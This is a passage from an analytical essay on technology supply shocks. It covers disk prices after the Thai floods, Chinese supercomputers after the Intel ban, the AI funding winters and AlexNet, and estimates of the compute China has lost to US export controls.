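Even then, the price had only returned to its pre-flood level, which left Backblaze two years behind its old trend. Its costs had been falling by about 30% a year before the floods, and at that rate it would have been paying about 2.2 cents by September 2013.

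Buyers could avoid some of the cost of the shortage. Backblaze estimated that its disks would have cost $1.78 million over those two years if prices had kept falling, and $2.92 million if it had kept buying the same model. It spent $2.31 million, so it avoided just over half of the extra cost. It switched manufacturers, removed disks from consumer external drives, and asked friends, family and customers to buy drives for it.

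Whether the old rate of decline came back is disputed. Backblaze thought in 2013 that prices for its newest disks were in line with the pre-flood trend, and its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, from 2022, describes the market as having returned to normal. But in the company's own figures, the decline appears to have stayed slower. Its price per gigabyte fell from 11.4 cents in 2009 to 4.4 cents in September 2011, or about 30% a year, and from 4.4 cents in September 2013 to 1.44 cents in November 2022, or about 11% a year. If prices had stayed two years behind the old trend, the 2022 price would have been about twice the trend level, but it was more than 15 times that level.

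The lag was widening, but the floods probably caused only part of it. David Rosenthal, who models the cost of long-term data storage, argues that the price decline was already slowing in 2010. Storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what it would have if the earlier trend had continued from 2010 (Rosenthal, 2017). In *Storage roundup July 2012*, Rosenthal (2012) calculated that without the floods, and with the 20% yearly improvement the industry was then projecting, 2014 prices would have been about half their pre-flood level. Analysts expected them to have only just returned to that level. The floods would then explain roughly a doubling of the price, and the slowdown that had already begun would explain the rest of the sevenfold gap.

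The split is rough, because the shock may have affected later progress too. Two suppliers dominated the market after the floods, and analysts gave this as one reason why prices stayed high. Backblaze wondered whether absorbing large acquisitions had delayed both companies' recovery and innovation. Still, extending the old 30–40% yearly decline past 2011 would greatly overstate the floods' effect. The same mistake is possible with AI if a chip shortage coincides with a slowdown that has other causes.

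Disk prices have recently risen again, this time because of demand. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that by September 2026, AI data centres had bought so much storage that the prices of hard disks and solid-state drives had doubled.

### Chinese supercomputers after the Intel ban

An export ban, unlike a flood, affects only some buyers. In 2015 the United States cut off China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) from Intel's chips. NUDT had built Tianhe-2, which had led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, since June 2013. Intel had supplied the machine's main processors and the accelerators that do most of its heavy calculation.

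eWeek reported that US regulators had already refused Intel an export licence for the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) then required a licence for all controlled exports to NUDT and three national supercomputing centres. The government believed their machines were contributing to work on nuclear explosives.

TOP500 reported that NUDT had planned to double Tianhe-2's peak speed to 110 petaflops during 2015 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second). NUDT instead designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. The design took about two years, according to a report by TOP500's Jack Dongarra that HPCwire (2017) covered. NUDT had hoped to install the new chips by 2016, but in September 2017 the upgrade was only a quarter complete.

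By then another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, had taken first place on its debut in the ranking in June 2016. It used Chinese processors and reached 93 petaflops on the ranking's standard test, almost three times Tianhe-2's result.

| Machine | Source of main computing chips | Peak speed (petaflops) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 upgrade, as planned | United States | 110 | 2015 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | China | 125 | June 2016 |
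| Tianhe-2 upgrade, as built | China | 95 | November 2017 (expected) |

NUDT's upgrade was therefore about two years late and slightly slower than planned. China as a whole kept first place, and within about a year of the upgrade's planned date it had a machine faster than the one NUDT had planned. A study of only the top of the ranking would have found almost no setback, even though NUDT had a clear one.

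TaihuLight is weak evidence that the ban caused a recovery. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, judged that the ban probably hadn't affected the machine's timetable, because its designers already planned to use the new Chinese processor. They had used an earlier version in a 2011 machine. NUDT's Matrix-2000 accelerator is better evidence. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* presented the plan for it as a sign that the ban was speeding up Chinese chip design, and Dongarra considered the finished accelerator about as fast as Intel's current one. China could replace the imports quickly partly because its chip designers were already experienced.

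The longer-term effect is much harder to measure. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019) extended the US controls to the other leading builders of China's next generation of machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) then added seven more organisations, including the supercomputing centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen and several chip designers. China stopped submitting new machines to the ranking after a series of these controls, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). Since entry is voluntary, China's absence from the top of the ranking doesn't show that it had fallen behind.

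In June 2026, LineShine, a machine at the Shenzhen centre with custom Chinese-designed processors, took first place in the TOP500 ranking. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2,198 petaflops, about a fifth faster than the leading American machine, El Capitan. But the ranking's standard test uses high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses lower precision, which specialised chips handle much faster. On a test that allows lower precision, LineShine came fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's speed. Its published specifications show no advanced AI chips, and Tech Wire Asia, citing Reuters, reports that limits on chipmaking tools are the likely reason.

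A government can also top the ranking with one very large machine, while AI companies need far more chips than that. In data from Pilz and colleagues, which cover an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, the United States had about 75% of the performance in early 2025 and China had 15%. The Chinese machines are therefore evidence that a country with an established chip industry can replace a few tens of thousands of imported processors within about two years, but much weaker evidence that it can replace millions of AI chips. They also can't show how far AI models would fall behind in the meantime, because supercomputer rankings measure only hardware speed.

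## Funding and hardware droughts in AI up to 2012

AI research has also had shortages, usually of money. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it both fall. *AI winter*, a Wikipedia article archived in 2014, gives the usual dates of 1974–80 and 1987–93, with smaller episodes from 1966 onwards. Computers kept improving throughout, because AI was a tiny part of their market. The winters therefore show what happens when researchers lose funding while computing, their main input, gets cheaper. Export controls create nearly the opposite situation, since Chinese developers can have the money but be unable to buy the chips.

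| Episode | Immediate cause | Size | Time until large-scale funding returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, 1966 | Critical report to government sponsors | Most of a programme that had cost $12–20 million in ten years | More than a decade |
| British AI, 1973 | Critical report to the main research funder | No reliable total | Ten years |
| US military speech research, 1976 | Dispute over test results | $3 million a year | Eight years |
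| Specialised AI computers, 1987 | Competition from ordinary computers | 45% fall in the largest maker's product revenue in two years | Never |
| US Strategic Computing programme, from 1985 | Budget cuts, then doubts about AI | About a quarter less than planned over four years | Never; priorities moved to scientific computing |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1992 | End of its term | ¥54 billion over 11 years | At once, for a different project |

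### Translation after the ALPAC report

In November 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which three US agencies had set up, advised against further spending on fully automatic translation. Hutchins (1996) reviews its evidence in *ALPAC*. The committee assumed that people took twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation, which made human translation cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Having people correct the output didn't save time. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside translators took at least 65.

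The committee put government spending over the previous ten years at $20 million. Hutchins thinks only about $12–13 million went to American translation research, because much of the military money seems to have been spent on computer equipment. In a later chapter, published in *Machine Translation*, Hutchins writes that the report effectively ended most research funding for the next decade. But some of the decline preceded the report. Harvard's project had ended in 1964, and Georgetown University's had received no funding since 1963. Other projects outlived the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

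No data series measures translation quality across these years. The committee printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration beside output from 1964 and judged the older ones more readable. But as Hutchins points out, the 1954 system only had to handle a small set of sentences, while the later ones worked on ordinary scientific text. Practical use is a better guide to progress. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, kept developing translation software, and the Air Force adopted his system, Systran, in 1970. Research shrank, but the technology stayed in use and improved slowly until new methods and commercial buyers arrived in the 1980s.

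### Britain and the United States in the 1970s

Britain's cuts to AI funding began with one laboratory. According to Lighthill (1973), the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was getting more and more applications for AI money. It asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, he offered a lay person's view based on two months of reading and discussion. He supported industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but not the attempt to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence.

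*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the report as a deliberate justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, Britain's most important AI centre. McCarthy, a founder of the field who reviewed the report, described its purpose more neutrally as helping the council decide on applications.

Michie's group had just built Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. The robotics work stopped, and for most of the decade only a few British universities did much AI research. The cuts seem to have done the most damage to research that needed expensive equipment. Cheaper work survived. In 1977 David Warren at Edinburgh produced a fast version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and a few years later Japan built its national AI project around logic programming.

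The United States cut AI funding less. Most of the money came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and around 1970 Congress began pressing the department to fund only work of direct military use. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and practical results from every project. Roland and Shiman (2002) find in *Strategic Computing* that the share of basic research in DARPA's computing office fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to 42% in 1980. The office's total budget stayed flat under Heilmeier, which was a real cut given high inflation. The budget had recovered to $82 million by 1982.

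Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, over what were supposedly the worst years. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh suspects that the cuts hurt a few elite laboratories most, and that their researchers later shaped how the field remembered the decade. Membership figures measure interest, so they can't show that research funding held up, but they are hard to reconcile with a collapse of the field.

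Large-scale funding returned to both countries in 1983, mostly out of fear of Japan. Britain's Alvey programme was worth about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million and companies the rest. AI was one of its four main areas, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Alvey restored research grants, university posts and links with industry, but not Edinburgh's early lead in robotics, and it ended without a successor of similar size.

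Alvey was also small by American standards. US federal funding for AI alone was $106 million in 1984, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Alvey averaged about £70 million a year, or roughly $95 million at the time, for all four of its areas, including the companies' share.

There is no continuous record of British and American capability to compare with these sums. The nearest thing to a shared test is DARPA's later series of annual speech-recognition evaluations, which Cambridge University entered. Cambridge's system was among the most accurate by the early 1990s, so Britain had no obvious lag, at least in speech recognition, twenty years after the Lighthill report.

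### The collapse of the late 1980s

The AI boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, announced in 1983, was supposed to spend $1 billion on AI and advanced computers over ten years. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh describes the slump that followed as the real AI winter and thinks it lasted two decades.

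Makers of Lisp machines were among the first to suffer. These were expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language. Product revenue at Symbolics, the largest maker, fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in fiscal 1988. Tech Monitor reported that the company was laying off 160 people, 17% of its staff, after AI software companies rewrote their tools to run on ordinary machines. By 1991 Symbolics was about a sixth of its peak size, according to Withington (1991), who explains that Lisp machine makers had too few buyers to afford the newest chip technology, so their products always lagged ordinary computers by a few generations.

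The collapse of the Lisp machine market was a disaster for Symbolics but not for AI researchers. The workstations that replaced Lisp machines were cheaper and improved faster, so the same research budget bought more compute after the collapse.

Strategic Computing had about a quarter less money than planned from 1985 to 1988. Its managers had planned to spend $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in each following year. According to Roland and Shiman, the money available in those four years was about $68 million, $104 million, $102 million and $132 million. Some of the gap is an accounting change, because research on gallium arsenide chips moved to the missile-defence programme. General cuts to the federal budget explain much of the rest.

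The cuts to AI itself came later and were uneven. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought AI needed new ideas more than money. Annual spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. Expert systems lost over 40% of their budget between 1988 and 1990, and a project to build a self-driving army vehicle lost all of its funding. But Schwartz gave speech recognition more money and started a new programme on neural networks.

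Other agencies kept spending, and total federal funding for AI rose every year from 1984 to 1988, when it reached $274 million, according to the National Research Council. The commercial crash therefore came before any fall in total public funding. The DARPA budget that included basic research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, often included in accounts of AI's funding droughts, ran for its full planned decade and a little longer. According to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, it cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. They built parallel computers with up to 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. American experts who saw the work in 1989 were impressed, though it was less ambitious than they had expected, the Los Angeles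 Times (1989) reported. When the project ended, a successor, the Real World Computing project, was already getting under way. Watkins, drawing on a 1992 New York Times article, lists the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers among the project's benefits.

AI's reputation fell further than its activity. Haigh finds that by 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. But the number of AI-related US patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because patent rules loosened. The AI winter was also not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea grew steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

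### What happened to capability

Unlike budgets and reputations, chess ratings show what AI systems could do, though only in one narrow skill. The ratings cover both AI winters. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | 1,450 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,200 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | 2,550 |

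Chess programs' ratings rose by 40 to 60 points a year in each interval, with no dip in the 1970s or the late 1980s. Faster computers were enough to produce most of this rise. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, had the program play against versions of itself and found that looking one half-move further ahead added roughly 200 points. Each extra half-move took about five or six times as much calculation. To gain 50 points a year, a program would need to look one half-move further ahead every four years, so its speed would have to double about every 20 months. Computers were getting faster at close to that rate.

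Computer chess also didn't depend much on the funding that was cut. Bell Labs paid for Belle, and Chess 4.7 ran on a borrowed commercial supercomputer. The ratings are good evidence that progress can continue through an AI winter when it comes mostly from better hardware, but much weaker evidence about fields that depended on grants.

Speech recognition comes closest to a true interruption followed by a restart. From 1971 DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on systems meant to understand 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY came close to the goal and may have passed it. But no one had settled the test rules in advance, and DARPA ended the programme after a dispute over the results. The agency didn't fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984. Roland and Shiman report that by 1987 a new Carnegie Mellon system could recognise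 1,000 words from any speaker with 95% accuracy.

The vocabulary was no larger than it had been eleven years earlier, but recognising speech from any speaker is much harder than recognising it from a few. Part of the progress had happened at IBM during the gap. James and Janet Baker had developed a statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon and took it to IBM in 1975, where they built a 1,000-word system that needed about an hour to decode a sentence. The 1987 system took ten times as long as the speech, or under a minute for a five-second sentence. When DARPA's money returned, researchers could use better methods and much faster computers that had been developed without it. That probably made the restart quicker, but it also means the field as a whole never stopped.

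No series of error rates covers the gap, because the continuous record starts with the annual evaluations that DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards set up afterwards. On recorded telephone conversations, the best systems got nearly half of all words wrong in the mid-1990s and about a fifth wrong in the early 2000s, then improved little for most of a decade. DARPA's speech funding declined in the late 1990s, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. Errors kept falling for several years after that, so the decline in funding can't fully explain the stall.

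Self-driving vehicles have no consistent performance series either. DARPA's army vehicle covered about a kilometre of road at 3.5 kilometres an hour in May 1985. After DARPA cancelled the project, Carnegie Mellon continued with its own vehicles, and in 1995 one of them steered itself for most of a drive across the United States. In DARPA's first desert race, in 2004, the best entry covered about 12 kilometres. A year later, five vehicles finished a course of more than 200 kilometres. These tasks are too different to estimate from them how many years the cancellation delayed progress.

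### Neural networks from *Perceptrons* to AlexNet

Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, had their own lean periods at different times. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early type, the perceptron, in the 1950s with money from the US Navy. In the book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons can't compute some basic functions. For example, a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections can't tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but researchers had no widely known way to train them. Most of the field already preferred programs that manipulate symbols by logical rules. Haigh notes that a leading 1983 textbook by Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

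Backpropagation revived neural networks. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, so that a network with several layers can learn. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Paul Werbos had proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, so the neglect may have delayed the field by about a decade.

The revival came just as the expert-systems boom was ending. The summary of another column by Haigh, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM, suggests that a loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. Schwartz's decisions at DARPA fit this explanation. A neglected branch of AI can do well during a drought for the field as a whole.

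Neural networks fell out of favour again in the mid-1990s, when many researchers turned to methods that were easier to train and had better theoretical support, such as support vector machines. This time, progress can be tracked on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A leading neural network had an error rate of 0.8% in 1998, and later networks reached 0.4% in 2003, 0.35% in 2010 and 0.23% in 2012. A support vector machine briefly took the lead with 0.56% in 2002. Networks kept improving while most of the field ignored them, but reading digits takes little compute, so these results wouldn't reveal a shortage of it.

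### Was AlexNet catch-up growth?

The second lean period ended in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. AlexNet missed the right category for 15.3% of the photographs, and the runner-up for 26.2%. The winning error rates in 2010 and 2011 were 28.2% and 25.8%. At that pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, the runner-up would have needed four to five more years to match AlexNet.

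The team trained AlexNet in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming graphics cards, which cost about $500 each. At full speed, the pair could perform about 3.2 trillion calculations a second. The Cray-1, a supercomputer introduced in 1976, had a theoretical peak of 160 million a second, according to Roland and Shiman. At that rate, it would have needed about 300 years to do what the cards could do in five and a half days.

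This resembles the overhang that Heninger looked for in other technologies. Neural networks had been short of money and attention while gamers paid for better chips, and performance then jumped. Most of the methods were old. Yann LeCun had trained the same general type of network to read digits in 1989. AlexNet's main additions were simpler units that sped up training, a technique to stop the network memorising its examples, and efficient software for graphics cards.

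But the cheap hardware hadn't been usable for long. Nvidia made its cards reasonably easy to program for general calculation only in 2007, and researchers were training neural networks on them within about two years. The data were also new. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, which became available only in 2009.

With more funding, researchers could have bought enough compute to train a network like AlexNet before 2012, though not as early as the 1980s. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In 1988, the Connection Machine CM2, one of the best parallel computers to come out of Strategic Computing, sustained 2 to 10 billion calculations a second. At that speed, a single training run would have taken between 19 months and eight years, and researchers need many runs to develop a method. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, could have finished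 a run in about a week, but it cost around $50 million and was built to simulate nuclear weapons. Lack of money might therefore have delayed a network like AlexNet by up to 15 years. The delay was probably much shorter, since for most of that time no one had a suitable set of photographs to train it on.

Cheap gaming hardware made the jump of 2012 possible, but the jump was only partly "catch-up growth". Neural networks had no earlier trend in photograph recognition to return to. The winning ImageNet error rate also kept falling, to below 4% by 2015, whereas progress should have slowed soon after 2012 if AlexNet had simply used up a stock of spare computing power. Technology companies had started to invest heavily, and the compute used in the largest training runs grew several-fold a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper.

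## How much computing power the export controls took from China

Chinese computing power has kept growing since the export controls began, so the loss is a shortfall against what China would otherwise have acquired. A rough calculation puts that shortfall at 30–60%. The range is wide because smugglers hide what they bring in, Chinese companies rent an unknown number of chips abroad, the US government has kept changing the rules, and no one knows how many chips China would have bought in a free market.

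### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted advanced chips and the tools for making them, according to a later Federal Register notice. It covered Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and anything more capable. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. They calculated about as fast as the A100 and its successor, the H100, respectively, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so Nvidia could still legally sell them to China. The US government closed this loophole in October 2023. By then Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over the year had passed $9 billion, as the policy analyst Gregory Allen told a committee of Congress.

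China probably gained more computing power from legal imports in the year after the October 2022 export controls than it had from 2020 until the controls began. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) estimates that Chinese customers bought about 63,000 H100 equivalents between 2020 and October 2022, and about 155,000 in A800s and H800s over the following year. A chip's H100 equivalent is its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's.

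Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the calculating speed of its contemporary, the H200, but very fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools. HBM is stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly.

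A US licence requirement froze orders for the H20 itself in April 2025, but in July Nvidia announced that it would get licences after all (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

In January 2026 the US government went further and relaxed its rules on exporting the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters can send China at most half as many units as they ship to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. But deliveries stalled amid regulatory uncertainty while Beijing promoted domestic hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s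 AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report.

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, targets this practice. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

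The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

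### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk puts the computing power available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, from four sources.

| Source | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings and sales data |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and chip specifications |
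| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the above |

The simulations draw thousands of random values for each unknown quantity and add up the results, so they depend heavily on the ranges their designers choose. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of hardware.

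A second ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million, by estimating the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. Its author says this method involves more guesswork than counting chips. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within a factor of ten.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in more detail by combining two calculations. The first starts with almost 300,000 H100 equivalents that went missing or that smugglers allegedly diverted, according to indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI lowered this number to account for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China. It then raised the number to 530,000, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the total. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely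 sales, which gives 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried more of Nvidia's newest chips.

Trade records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, that is around 1.1 million H100s, or more computing power if many of the chips are newer. This is higher than Epoch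 AI's median, but it may include most of another year of smuggling, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

Rented chips are the largest source and the least certain. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none answered. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. This objection seems weak, since a training run can take place entirely inside the foreign data centre. The US government evidently thinks Chinese companies can train this way, because preventing it is a stated purpose of the November rule.

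These differences in scope explain why published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute vary so much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives just over 5% at the end of 2025, but counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives about 10% of the compute added since 2022, based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is about 14% of the world stock it assumes, 20 million H100 equivalents.

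### Huawei's output

Huawei makes more than three quarters of the domestic computing power in ChinaTalk's count. The best-known projection of its output is McGuire's, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published in December 2025. McGuire multiplies the performance of each company's chips by the number it is likely to make. By this estimate, the chips Huawei makes would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

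These percentages come from McGuire's aggressive scenario, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice as many as he thought likely. In his median scenario, Huawei's share is under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027. The share falls even though Huawei's production at least doubles each year, because Nvidia is also making more chips and each new generation of them is much faster.

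Later estimates are closer to the aggressive scenario. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's total is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

Much of this output contains foreign parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. Chinese companies also bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is making this year, only about 240,000 have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that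 Chinese suppliers can probably make, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

The memory controls have therefore taken about two years to reach their full effect. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Supply should then improve, since China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, which is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

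### What a chip's speed leaves out

H100 equivalents measure how fast a chip can calculate under ideal conditions. By this measure, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Real performance also depends on memory, the links between chips, software and manufacturing.

A processor sits idle if its memory can't supply data fast enough. Memory speed matters so much that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving users, according to ChinaTalk, even though it calculates much more slowly. Huawei is also closer to Nvidia in memory speed than in calculating speed. The HBM version of its Ascend 950 moves 4 terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300, while the B300 calculates almost seven times as fast. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

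Large jobs also need fast links between chips. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. A newer Huawei system will join 8,192, but data travelling between distant chips will have to share connections. The system's real speed will depend on how well software keeps related work on neighbouring chips.

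Software is a bigger weakness. Nvidia has refined CUDA for more than fifteen years, while developers complain that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is unstable and poorly documented. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Huawei chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's older Ascend 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, although the chips' specifications imply about 76%.

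Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, affects how many chips Huawei can make and at what cost. Blablová and Rahman report yields below 50% at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same generation of technology. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei cut each of the two dies in the Ascend 950 from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. The new chip's rated speed is lower than the 910C's.

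Most of these factors make China's position worse than it looks from the count of H100 equivalents. The main exception is memory speed, which matters most for serving users.

### Training and serving

The early export controls restricted training much more than serving. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together on one calculation, so it depends on calculating speed, fast links between chips and reliable software. Serving a model means answering many separate requests, which companies can spread over weaker chips. The controls limited calculating speed and, at first, link speed, but left Nvidia's weaker H20 chip on sale.

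ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips to run models for users and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in their data from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

Serving AI models to users became harder in April 2025, when the H20 ban cut off the best chip China could legally buy for it. Huawei couldn't fill the gap immediately. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that Western hardware was still producing most of DeepSeek's output for users. Huawei has since designed one version of the Ascend 950 for reading users' prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answers. This lets it save scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the other version.

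The export controls probably hurt training more than inference up to April 2025. It is unclear which they have hurt more since then, because companies don't publish how they divide their chips between the two and can move some chips from one to the other.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

McGuire sees Huawei's position as evidence that the controls are working. The US and its allies have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and SMIC still uses 5–7 nanometre-class technology while TSMC has moved several generations ahead. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

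The opposing view is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at 50% in May 2025. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, reports that this revenue grew almost 14-fold in nine quarters, to $4.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with $7.5 billion for the whole year unless most of the year's sales came in that quarter, but revenue clearly grew fast.

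More customers may also help Huawei improve its chips, because Chinese laboratories that run demanding work on them expose faults that Huawei can fix. American laboratories have done much the same for Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

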